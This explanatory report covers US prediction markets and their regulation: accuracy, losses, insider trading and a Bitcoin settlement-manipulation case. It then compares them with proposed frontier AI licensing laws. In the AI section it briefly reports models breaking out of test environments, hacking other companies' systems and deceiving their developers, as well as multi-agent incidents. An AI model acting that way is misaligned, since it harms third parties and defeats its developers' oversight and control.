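Elections, which the CFTC and Kalshi spent two years fighting over, are now a small part of the business. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) put trading on the 2026 elections at $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections. Traders had already put $3.1 billion into contracts on the 2028 elections, nearly all of it on the presidential race.

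### How good the forecasts are

A price works as a probability if contracts that trade at 70 cents pay out about 70 percent of the time. Le (2026) tested this in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* with data on 64.7 million Kalshi trades in 210,608 contracts, from July 2021 to the end of 2025. Le excluded trades priced below 5 cents or above 95 cents, which left 58.7 million.

Le's main measure is a slope, *b*. Leaving aside any general tilt towards Yes or No, the true odds equal the market's odds raised to the power *b*:

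- If *b* is 1, the price is right.
- If *b* is above 1, the price is too close to 50 cents.
- If *b* is below 1, the price is too extreme.

Sports contract prices were a good guide to the odds in the last two days before a result. Their calibration slopes ran from 0.90 to 1.10, close to the ideal of 1, so a contract priced at 70 cents won roughly 70 percent of the time. More than a month ahead, the slope was 1.74, and prices were a less reliable guide.

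Political prices were too close to 50 cents. Between two days and a month before the result, their slope was 1.83, meaning that the odds implied by a price had to be raised to the power 1.83 to match the actual odds. A 70-cent price therefore meant a probability of about 83 percent. Weather prices in the last hour were too far from 50 cents, with a slope of 0.69, so a 70-cent price meant about 64 percent. Le estimates that noise accounts for about half of the variation among the slopes, and the data end before most of the growth in trading.

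On markets that forecast economic data, the CFTC relies on "Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets" (2026), a paper by Anthony Diercks, Jared Dean Katz and Jonathan Wright in the Federal Reserve's discussion series. According to Crane and Strumpf's *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Diercks, Katz and Wright found that Kalshi's markets predict inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as Bloomberg's survey of forecasters. The CFTC also quotes the Federal Reserve paper's suggestion that market prices may describe the range of plausible outcomes better than surveys or traditional derivatives do. For instance, a set of contracts on inflation above 2.5, 3 and 3.5 percent gives a probability for each range, while a survey's consensus is a single figure. These findings are probably the best evidence that event contracts inform the public,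 but they concern a type of contract that makes up less than 1 percent of Kalshi's trading.

Crane and Strumpf studied Kalshi's first month of election trading in 2024, using data that Kalshi supplied. They scored each forecaster by the squared difference between its daily probability and the result, so lower scores are better and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25. In the national race, the four markets without tight limits on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while the three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

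The national comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only one event. A forecaster who gave Donald Trump a constant 60 percent chance of winning scored 0.16 when he won but would have scored 0.36 if he had lost (lower is better). Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but results in those states tend to move together. In 24 House districts where people traded less than $250,000 in total, the FiveThirtyEight model did better, scoring 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241.

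*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Clinton and Huang, which found that the most visible and most heavily traded platform of the 2024 campaign was also the least accurate. Crane and Strumpf, by contrast, found Kalshi and Polymarket similarly accurate in every group of contests.

Kalshi's traders were unrepresentative, since 86 percent were men and half were under 30. Critics had also argued that prices would reflect the politics of such a group, but 60 percent of the volume went to Republican positions even though it came from areas that had voted only 28 percent Republican. People who traded once mostly bought Harris and did worst. Those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and their neighbourhoods' politics did not predict which side they took.

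### Does sports trading do the public any good?

The CFTC's case for sports contracts rests partly on the information in their prices. Le found that the prices are accurate shortly before a game, which supports the agency. But the public gains only if the prices reveal something people did not already know, and licensed bookmakers publish odds on the same games. A restaurant owner near a stadium can look up those odds for free. Le compared Kalshi with Polymarket, not with bookmakers, so the study can't show how much the contracts add to those odds, though the gain is probably small.

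Hedging would be a second benefit, but the growth in institutional trading does not show that businesses are using the contracts to manage risk. Institutional trading on Kalshi rose from $622.7 million in April 2026 to $26.3 billion in October, excluding market makers, the firms that continually quote prices. The institutions on these platforms fall into three groups, the economist Eric Zitzewitz told Chernikova, and none of the three is hedging a business risk. Some make markets, some take the other side of customers' combos, and some profit from small traders' habits, such as paying too much for longshots.

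Some traders do use event contracts as real hedges. In April an environmental hedge fund used a contract on California's auction of carbon allowances. The Houston broker Greenlight Commodities arranged the trade. John Conlon, a Greenlight director, said every trade the firm had arranged was a genuine hedge, for sums between $25,000 and $7 million. However, the firm had only about five active clients and generally did not know their underlying positions. It had first pitched the idea to its natural gas and power customers, but none took it up.

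Event contracts can work as hedges, as the exchanges said, but there is little sign that many people use them that way. Nobody publishes what share of trading volume is hedging.

### Who loses money

Kalshi says it does not profit when customers lose, but some of them do lose, and the best figures come from the New York City Council, which obtained data from Kalshi. Gouker (2026), in *Making Sports Event Contracts 21+ Feels Like A No-Brainer?*, reprints its findings:

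| Kalshi's individual users in New York City | Accounts | Net losses, January to October 2026 | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 | 51,000 | $8.9 million | about $175 |
| Aged 21 and over | 433,000 | $43.6 million | about $100 |

An average loss of $100 over ten months is modest, but the average includes people who won and people who hardly used their accounts, and it does not show how many people lost their savings. The youngest users made about 4 percent of the trades but accounted for 17 percent of the losses.

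In August, *Young Kalshi users have traded an estimated $3.9B on sports* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported CNN's estimate that users aged 18 to 21 had traded $5.4 billion on Kalshi in 2026, including $3.9 billion on sport. Kalshi replied that they make up only 3.14 percent of its volume. But if the rest of the country resembles New York, their share of the losses is several times larger than that, which weakens Kalshi's defence.

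Institutions in New York gained about $340 million over the same period, according to a post by the analyst Brad Allen that Gouker reproduces. Allen also recalled that Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, had said in August that New Yorkers had won $200 million on Kalshi. That may well have been true of New Yorkers as a whole, since the institutions' gains exceeded the public's losses.

*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) summarizes research on trading records from Kalshi and Polymarket, which found that a small group of sophisticated traders takes most of the gains at the expense of ordinary customers. Trading is also concentrated, with the largest 1 percent of accounts making 79.2 percent of trades by value in the data behind *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

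Ordinary customers can lose money at a low rate. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) covers about a day's trading in five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin. Ordinary customers accounted for 55 percent of the $10.38 million volume and lost a net $66,700, or about 1.2 cents for each dollar they traded. That is less than a bookmaker's usual margin, but a customer can bet again every five minutes, so small losses can add up quickly.

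Addiction researchers also worry about the speed of trading and the endless choice of events. A paper in *Science* in April 2026, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, warned that an unending stream of new events removes natural stopping points and might lead vulnerable people to trade compulsively. The paper does not count the people harmed. No published study appears to measure how many event contract traders develop a gambling problem, or whether those people would otherwise have bet elsewhere.

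### Trading on secrets

In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army, with using classified information about the January operation against Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They say he made about $410,000 on thirteen Polymarket trades. It was the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, according to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026). The CFTC brought its own case the same month. CBS News' *Wall Street or Vegas?* described an anonymous trader who made more than $400,000 by betting $32,000 on Maduro's downfall hours before President Trump announced his capture.

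In another suspicious case, six new Polymarket accounts bought Yes contracts for as little as ten cents in the hours before the US and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, and made about $1.2 million, according to *ForesightFlow* (2026). *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* links the same number of accounts and the same sum to an Iranian strike on Israel in October 2024, so the date is uncertain. Trades like these cheat the people on the other side, and they could also warn the target of a secret attack if the price jumps beforehand.

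*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises two attempts to estimate how common such trading is. Mitts and Ofir searched for bets whose size, timing and success did not look like chance, and flagged about $143 million in profits. Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and identified 1,950 that may have traded on non-public information. Both figures are uncertain because a search for unusual success will also find some lucky and skilful traders.

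Nearly all this evidence comes from Polymarket, but that doesn't prove other exchanges have less insider trading. Polymarket records its offshore trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can trace each account. A conventional exchange such as Kalshi doesn't publish that information, so outsiders depend on the exchange or the CFTC to find insiders.

### Fixing the result

The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from Dai and colleagues, who studied a Polymarket contract launched on 12 February 2026. The contract pays a dollar if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds Yes contracts can buy a large amount of Bitcoin in the final seconds to push the price above its starting level, collect the payout and then sell the Bitcoin.

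After the launch, lopsided trading in the last ten seconds before each deadline rose by about 50 percent on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The price then partly reversed, which would not normally happen if the buyers had been acting on real news. The researchers classed the 10 percent of windows with the most unusual final trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. A side that the market gave at least a 90 percent chance just before the end lost 1 percent of the time in normal windows, but 34 percent of the time in manipulated windows where the late trading went against it.

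Researchers identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows over two months. Ordinary customers lost $7.6 million. The researchers selected the accounts by profit and could not observe intentions, so the group probably includes some lucky traders.

In August Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, soon calculated over 60 seconds. A push on the price in the last ten seconds then counted for only a sixth as much. The unusual trading largely disappeared. Profits of the accounts identified as manipulators before the change fell from $7.4 million to $8,000 over an equal period, though some drop would be expected in any group chosen for past success. The late pushes are better evidence of the change's effect, because they no longer decided who won.

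A small change in a contract's terms therefore stopped most of the cheating. But Polymarket announced the change only after the researchers had posted their paper and Bloomberg had reported on it. The contract was trading on the offshore market, where the CFTC's ban on contracts that traders can readily manipulate did not apply.

### The election fears of 2023

When the CFTC asked to keep its ban on Kalshi's election contracts in place in 2024, it could cite only small markets and a few failed attempts to move prices. People have now traded more than $11 billion on the 2024 and 2026 elections, and no one appears to have shown that traders faked a poll or changed their votes for profit.

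The most famous case of suspected manipulation, a French trader's $45 million bet on Trump on Polymarket in 2024, turned out not to be manipulation. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the bet temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that manipulation probably explained the high price, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

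Smart and colleagues also simulated an election market to see how a very rich, biased trader could affect the price. Such a trader could move it temporarily, in proportion to their share of the money in the market. The effect was larger and lasted longer when the other traders learned slowly or followed the crowd. The simulation can't show whether a false price would change an election, a question the researchers call "empirically unresolved".

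Nechepurenko thinks any influence the markets have on elections would work mainly through donors, journalists and party leaders, since the evidence that forecasts sway ordinary voters is weak. After President Biden's debate in June 2024, Polymarket's odds that he would withdraw rose from about 19 percent to about 50 percent within a day, and party leaders could see those odds while they decided what to do. Nobody can say how much the odds mattered, because the leaders had also watched the debate.

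The lack of known cases is limited evidence against the CFTC's prediction. Finding someone who profited from a fake poll requires connecting a pollster with a trading account, which only the exchanges and the authorities can do.

### Who was watching

Oversight has not kept up with trading. New listings jumped in 2025, but the CFTC's current leadership had opened no public interest reviews by June 2026. A staff shortage may explain why an agency reviews few contracts, but hardly why it reviews none. The CFTC did act against Van Dyke, which shows it can pursue a flagrant case on a market it does not supervise. EconoTimes also mentions a CNBC report of a federal investigation into Polymarket.

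Outsiders supplied much of what the public knows. Academics found the Bitcoin manipulation, and a city council obtained the figures on losses by age and found deceptive marketing. According to Gouker, Polymarket's representatives acknowledged problems with a promotional programme whose advertisements showed fictitious profits on a mock trading site. The council will hold a hearing on 14 December, according to The Riverdale Press' *City council findings on prediction markets* (2026). The CFTC's own data should improve once its new reporting rule takes effect in January 2027.

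### What would have happened anyway

Legal change in the United States caused only part of this. In the first month of legal election trading in 2024, customers bought about $338 million of contracts on Kalshi, about 4 percent of the $8.5 billion that Radde counts for the 2024 elections on Kalshi and Polymarket together, although the two figures may not measure volume in the same way. Most of the election trading that year took place offshore and would have happened even if Judge Cobb had upheld the ban. Most of the known insider trading and manipulation would also have happened, because it took place on a market that never needed the CFTC's permission to list a contract.

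Sports betting was also a large and growing business before Kalshi offered it. A survey by the Siena Research Institute and St. Bonaventure University found that 27 percent of Americans had an active sportsbook account and 15 percent had bought sports event contracts, according to Covers. Many of the contract buyers presumably also have sportsbook accounts, so some of the new trading has probably replaced ordinary bets.

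The effect of the listings is easiest to see among people under 21. Most states bar them from sportsbooks, but Kalshi accepts them from age 18. Some of the 51,000 in New York City would have found another way to bet, but many probably would not have. The listings also brought sports trading to adults in states that do not allow sports betting.

Courts have blocked Kalshi's sports contracts in some states and protected them in others. Researchers could compare gambling losses and helpline calls between the two groups, but the comparison could be biased if the states that fought hardest also have the most to lose.

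## What would licensing frontier AI mean, and how like event contracts is it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A licensing law would forbid a company to release or build such a model without official permission. The United States has no such law. In December 2026, Congress had one bill that would create a licence and two that would let the government stop dangerous releases without requiring permission for every model.

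### What a licence could cover

A licence for the developer would work like the CFTC's licence for an exchange. The company would show that it has adequate security and safety staff, and the regulator could withdraw the licence if standards slipped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed something like this to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, asking for a new agency to license any project above a certain scale of capability. No American law requires such a licence. New York has begun to register large developers, as The Paypers reported in November 2026, but registration only identifies them to the state.

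A licence for the training run would apply earlier, before the months of computing that produce a model. This matters because some of the harm has come from models that were not on sale, and a licence required only at release would have come too late to prevent it. Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat from California, complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

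Licensing the release of a model most resembles approving an event contract, because the regulator would review one finished product. But developers release models in two ways. Most American companies keep the model on their own computers and sell access to it. Others publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it.

A licence for a use would control what people do with a model, not the model itself. The Food and Drug Administration already reviews many medical devices that contain AI before they go on sale. Licensing uses works for hospitals, which apply for permission, but does little about a criminal who wants to use a model to break into a bank.

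### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. None would override stronger state laws, although *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have overridden them.

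| Bill | Position in December 2026 | Who would test models | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Introduced on 3 December | Independent organisations | Refusal of the approval that each advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | An order from the Commerce Secretary |
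| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent organisations | In the July version, a court order |

Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the full sense. The SAFE AI Act would give the government a veto, rather like the CFTC's power under the Special Rule, but models would have to meet government standards, and government testers would already have examined them. The FRONTIER Act is closer to self-certification with an outside auditor, and it contains no binding federal safety standards. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the July version, state and federal attorneys general could go to court to stop a release that a verifier had judged too dangerous.

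The July version covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that total. Operations used in any later substantial modification also count, so a developer who trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 5 × 10²⁵ on a major upgrade would exceed the threshold. The bill applies its higher tiers of coverage only to the developers that spend the most. It would also create a licence, but for the verifiers.

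The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards controlling training. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the resources they put into building them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. By comparison, within 18 months of Kalshi certifying its first sports contracts, the CFTC had proposed the rule that would allow most of them.

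Celeste Maloy of Utah is the only Republican among the three bills' main sponsors. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Permission without a law

The Trump administration already controls some releases informally. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order that invited developers to submit their most cyber-capable models for a 30-day review but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)). Three weeks later OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the administration's request, and Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved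 customers* (2026)).

In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official said it doesn't provide approvals (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of CNBC's report). In August the White House finalised a framework for testing models but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

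This arrangement is stricter than the one for event contracts, even though its legal basis looks weaker. When the CFTC asked Crypto.com to suspend its Super Bowl contract, the company refused and nothing happened to it. OpenAI complied with a request that also had no statute behind it, and one likely reason is that the government could take harsher action. The Commerce Department has used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

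Informal approval leaves no order to challenge in court. People who objected to sports contracts had this problem, and so does a developer whose release the White House delays by telephone. The MONITOR Act would at least turn the practice into a legal procedure, which is probably the best argument for it, even for people who dislike licensing.

### State laws and the European Union

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws passed by California, New York and Illinois, which are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. None of the three states requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

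California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, it gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's July 2026 summary, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

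The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 federal draft, with the rules in California and New York. Reportable incidents in both states include some in which a model deceives its own developer, but the federal draft left those out.

Under these laws, as in self-certification, the developer writes the framework and vouches for its own product. But the developer also has to publish its reasoning, whereas Kalshi and Crypto.com both kept their legal analysis of the Super Bowl contracts confidential, so the public could not check it.

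In the European Union, the European Commission does not have to approve a general-purpose AI model before it goes on the market, but it can act afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

### The case for licensing

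In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the best-known early case for regulating frontier AI, Markus Anderljung and colleagues argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that capabilities can spread quickly to other people. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce them, for which licensing was one option. If all three points are right, a regulator that waits for evidence of harm will act too late to do much.

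In 2023, the obvious objection to licensing frontier AI was that the danger was speculative. Over the next two years, politics also turned against licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, and that the federal government later opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it worried about slowing development.

Events in 2026 weakened that reply. In April Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, with unprecedented cyber capabilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the debate afterwards, especially among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such risks for months. By September more than a dozen organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, were asking senators for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Their letter,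 published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), cites "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts.

The incidents are evidence that developers can lose control of their models. They are weaker evidence for requiring a licence at release, since some of the models involved had not been released. They support inspections inside the companies at least as strongly as they support a licence.

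### The case against

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing is neither feasible nor effective. They expected training costs to keep falling until too many people could build a capable model for licensing to control who did. They also thought licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, so that one flaw could affect many products. They preferred to strengthen society's defences against particular harms.

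Supporters of licensing can answer the point about concentration by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's thresholds do. But if costs fall as the critics expect, a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover more small companies each year. Better training methods would also let dangerous models fall below it, so someone would have to keep revising the threshold.

The White House's secret framework has given incumbents an advantage without any licensing law. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A published statute with the same requirements would treat small companies better.

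Open models are harder to license because a developer who publishes weights cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. A serious licensing regime would probably refuse permission to publish the most dangerous ones. Researchers and small businesses would lose models they value, and the rule would not stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from publishing theirs. A licence could still give defenders time. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a handful of partners, and a few months of restricted access might let companies repair the flaws that such a model can find. Whether the delay is worth the drawbacks depends on how far behind the best open models are and how fast the defenders work.

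The remaining objection is that no one knows what tests a model should have to pass. The *Washington Examiner* article argues for licensing private verifiers instead of paying CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." But private verifiers would need tests too, so the argument counts against every kind of licence. It is a better reason to fund the tests first.

### What one case can prove

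Event contracts are a single case, chosen because the outcome was striking. The case shows that a product can reach millions of customers under a statute that lets the regulator prohibit it, without the regulator ever deciding whether to do so. One case cannot show how often that happens, or that a different law would have produced a better result.

Lessons from event contracts apply to AI if what caused the outcome is also true of AI, not merely because both products are new and both regulators were slow. The CFTC's silence mattered because the law let sellers start without an answer, and an AI law could do the same. Other causes depended on the nature of the contracts, so lessons based on them often don't apply to AI.

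### Customers and bystanders

Frontier AI is already on sale, as sports contracts were when Congress debated them. But each new model is a separate product, so a regulator could refuse to license next year's model while leaving this year's on the market. It could therefore act before anyone used the new model, much as Congress could with film futures in 2010, before anyone had traded them. Refusing would still be difficult, because developers depend on new models for revenue and would lobby hard against delays.

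Most of the documented harm from event contracts falls on customers, who lose money but at least chose to trade. Others suffer too, such as a quarterback injured by someone trying to win a bet, or soldiers whose mission is revealed by a suspicious price. The harms that licensing frontier AI is meant to prevent fall largely on people who never used the model, such as the owners of the systems it attacks.

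Under the CFTC's new rule, strong demand counts in a contract's favour, which makes some sense if customers are the main people at risk and know what they are buying. But demand for an AI model is no evidence of whether it is safe for bystanders. The SAFE AI Act accordingly includes a liability rule that would make developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

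### Refunds and recalls

An exchange can usually undo a contract that has not yet paid out. If a Yes buyer paid 60 cents and a No buyer paid 40, the clearinghouse holds the whole dollar and can return each payment. If the first buyer has since sold the Yes for 75 cents, refunding the two current holders takes $1.15, so either someone gives up 15 cents or the exchange covers it. The amounts are still known, and the worst outcome is a dispute over money. Once a contract has paid out and the winner has spent the money, it is harder to recover, but the loser could in principle be compensated.

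A developer that hosts its own model can switch it off. Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. These measures limit future harm but do not return stolen data. Published weights pose a worse problem because no one can recall them. Anyone who downloaded a copy can keep running it, alter it and pass it on, whatever a court or regulator orders later.

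Suppose that selling a product during a review brings a benefit *B* if the product is safe and does irreversible damage *L* if it isn't. If the chance of harm is *p*, selling during the review is the better gamble only when (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, which means that *p* must be below *B*/(*B* + *L*). That threshold is 50 percent if *L* equals *B*, and about 0.1 percent if *L* is a thousand times *B*.

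Nobody knows these numbers for a frontier model, but they are why someone can reasonably support self-certification for a contract on the Oscars and oppose it for model weights. Under the CFTC's rule, a harmful contract may trade for up to 100 days before the agency issues an order. That would be reckless for a product that anyone can copy on the first day.

### Foreign sellers and copies

Much event trading happens offshore regardless of what the CFTC decides, and the agency treats that as a reason to allow contracts. Banning an event contract still protects many people, because most Americans won't go to much trouble to reach a foreign website, and an offshore exchange harms only the people who use it.

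Few companies can train a frontier model. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. That small number makes the industry easier to supervise than a business that anyone with a website can enter. But if a foreign company publishes a dangerous model, it may harm Americans who have never heard of it. Domestic licensing cannot protect them from that, so the offshore argument is stronger for AI in the long run than it was for football contracts. The best reply is to seek an international agreement as well. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government in July to support one.

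### How well can anyone measure the risk?

The terms of an event contract fit on a few pages, and once people trade it, records show who lost money and whether the price was accurate. The facts about losses and manipulation existed, though outsiders, not the CFTC, uncovered many of them.

For AI, the facts themselves are uncertain. A test can show that a model is able to break into a network, but if the model fails, the testers may just not have found the right way to prompt it. Several AI companies have promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make sure the results are useful. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want mandatory audits are still learning what auditing involves.

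A frontier AI regulator would have far fewer products to review. If five labs each released four major models a year, it would review 20, compared with the 1,600 or so event contracts that exchanges listed in 2025. Each review would take much more skill, and the Institute for Security and Technology warns that a check before release would constrain labs only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. But with enough money, an agency could plausibly examine 20 models well.

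### Do the companies want a licence?

Kalshi and Polymarket, which run federally licensed exchanges, want federal regulation, while DraftKings and FanDuel, which hold state licences, prefer state regulation. Each company supports the regulator that already permits its business, which suggests that an industry's request for regulation is weak evidence about whether the regulation is strict.

The leading AI companies also ask for rules. Schiff wrote in September that he was glad they were "clamoring for regulation" (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. A company spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes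 law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026).

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to block a dangerous release. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

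The AI companies want regulation, but they may not want a licence that an official could refuse. OpenAI asked for something like one in 2023, when few people expected Congress to act. Kalshi similarly asked for "firm lines" around war and assassination, which would have affected little of its business because most of it was sport. A developer's support for a licence would be more convincing if the licence could block its own next model.

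## How should a licensing law for AI be written?

Whether a licence could stop a developer's next model depends on clauses that get little attention while Congress debates a bill. Five such clauses shaped the approval of event contracts. They determined what happens when the regulator doesn't answer, who has to prove what, what key words mean, whether sales continue during a review, and how long a review may take. Each has a counterpart in current AI bills and proposals.

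### When the regulator doesn't answer

Since 2000, event contracts have been allowed to trade without CFTC review, and sports contracts reached the public that way. The CFTC wrote in June 2026 that the Special Rule should have "only a limited application". That view is natural for an agency whose power to block contracts is an exception to a general permission to trade them.

The AI proposals differ on what happens if the regulator does not act. Under Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, each advanced model would need approval, so a model would stay off the market until the regulator acted. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require government testing before release, but according to the Institute for Security and Technology, the testers could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. A budget cut could then cause missed deadlines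 and allow developers to release models without the required tests.

The lesson from event contracts, that an agency's silence should not count as approval, also applies to AI. Caution is one reason. Another is that if a product is allowed because the agency did nothing, its opponents have no decision to challenge. A developer whose product is refused that way still has a remedy, because federal law lets a court order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed, although the court can't dictate what the agency decides. A developer with a finished model also has the lawyers and the motive to sue, which members of the public rarely have.

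### The burden of proof

Exchanges once had to show that a new contract was not contrary to the public interest, but since 2010 the burden of proof has been on the CFTC. Representative Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, wants AI developers to carry that burden and "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government. As Hashim describes the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that a model is dangerous. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale. In June, Anthropic had proposed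 something much stricter, a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed.

Developers should carry the burden of proof mainly because they hold the test results and can run more tests. The law must also state how low the risk of a catastrophe has to be, because assigning the burden may not change the decision. If the evidence puts that risk at 10 percent, the model goes on sale whether the regulator must prove that it is probably dangerous or the developer must prove that it is probably safe.

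The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. If this is applied as arithmetic, a model with $50 billion of expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of doing $4 trillion of damage would pass, because the expected damage is only $40 billion. The people who suffer the damage might get none of the benefits. A fixed ceiling on risk would protect them better, although nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to apply either rule exactly. In the meantime, a law could require developers to pass named tests and to show that their safeguards withstand expert attempts to break them. Developers can meet both requirements, but nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities.

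### Key words

The CFTC left "gaming" undefined for fifteen years and lost its case over election contracts when a judge supplied a definition. The provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability in OpenAI's blueprint all depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint also leaves undefined. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, under which the government had still not settled after four years what counted as a critical incident.

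The FRONTIER Act is drafted much more carefully. The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Under the "single incident" wording, if criminals used a model to steal $2 million from each of 600 companies, a developer could argue that the $1.2 billion total came from 600 separate incidents and so fell outside the definition. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft did not require a single incident, which means the drafters narrowed the definition within weeks.

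A precise definition can also go out of date, which was never much of a danger with "gaming". The July text lets the regulator raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, even though it also directs the regulator to consider more efficient training methods, which are a reason to lower it. Another bill uses the same threshold and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, but the change would need a joint resolution of Congress to take effect, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If someone found a way to train a dangerous model with half as many operations, the regulator under either bill would have to wait for Congress to change the threshold.

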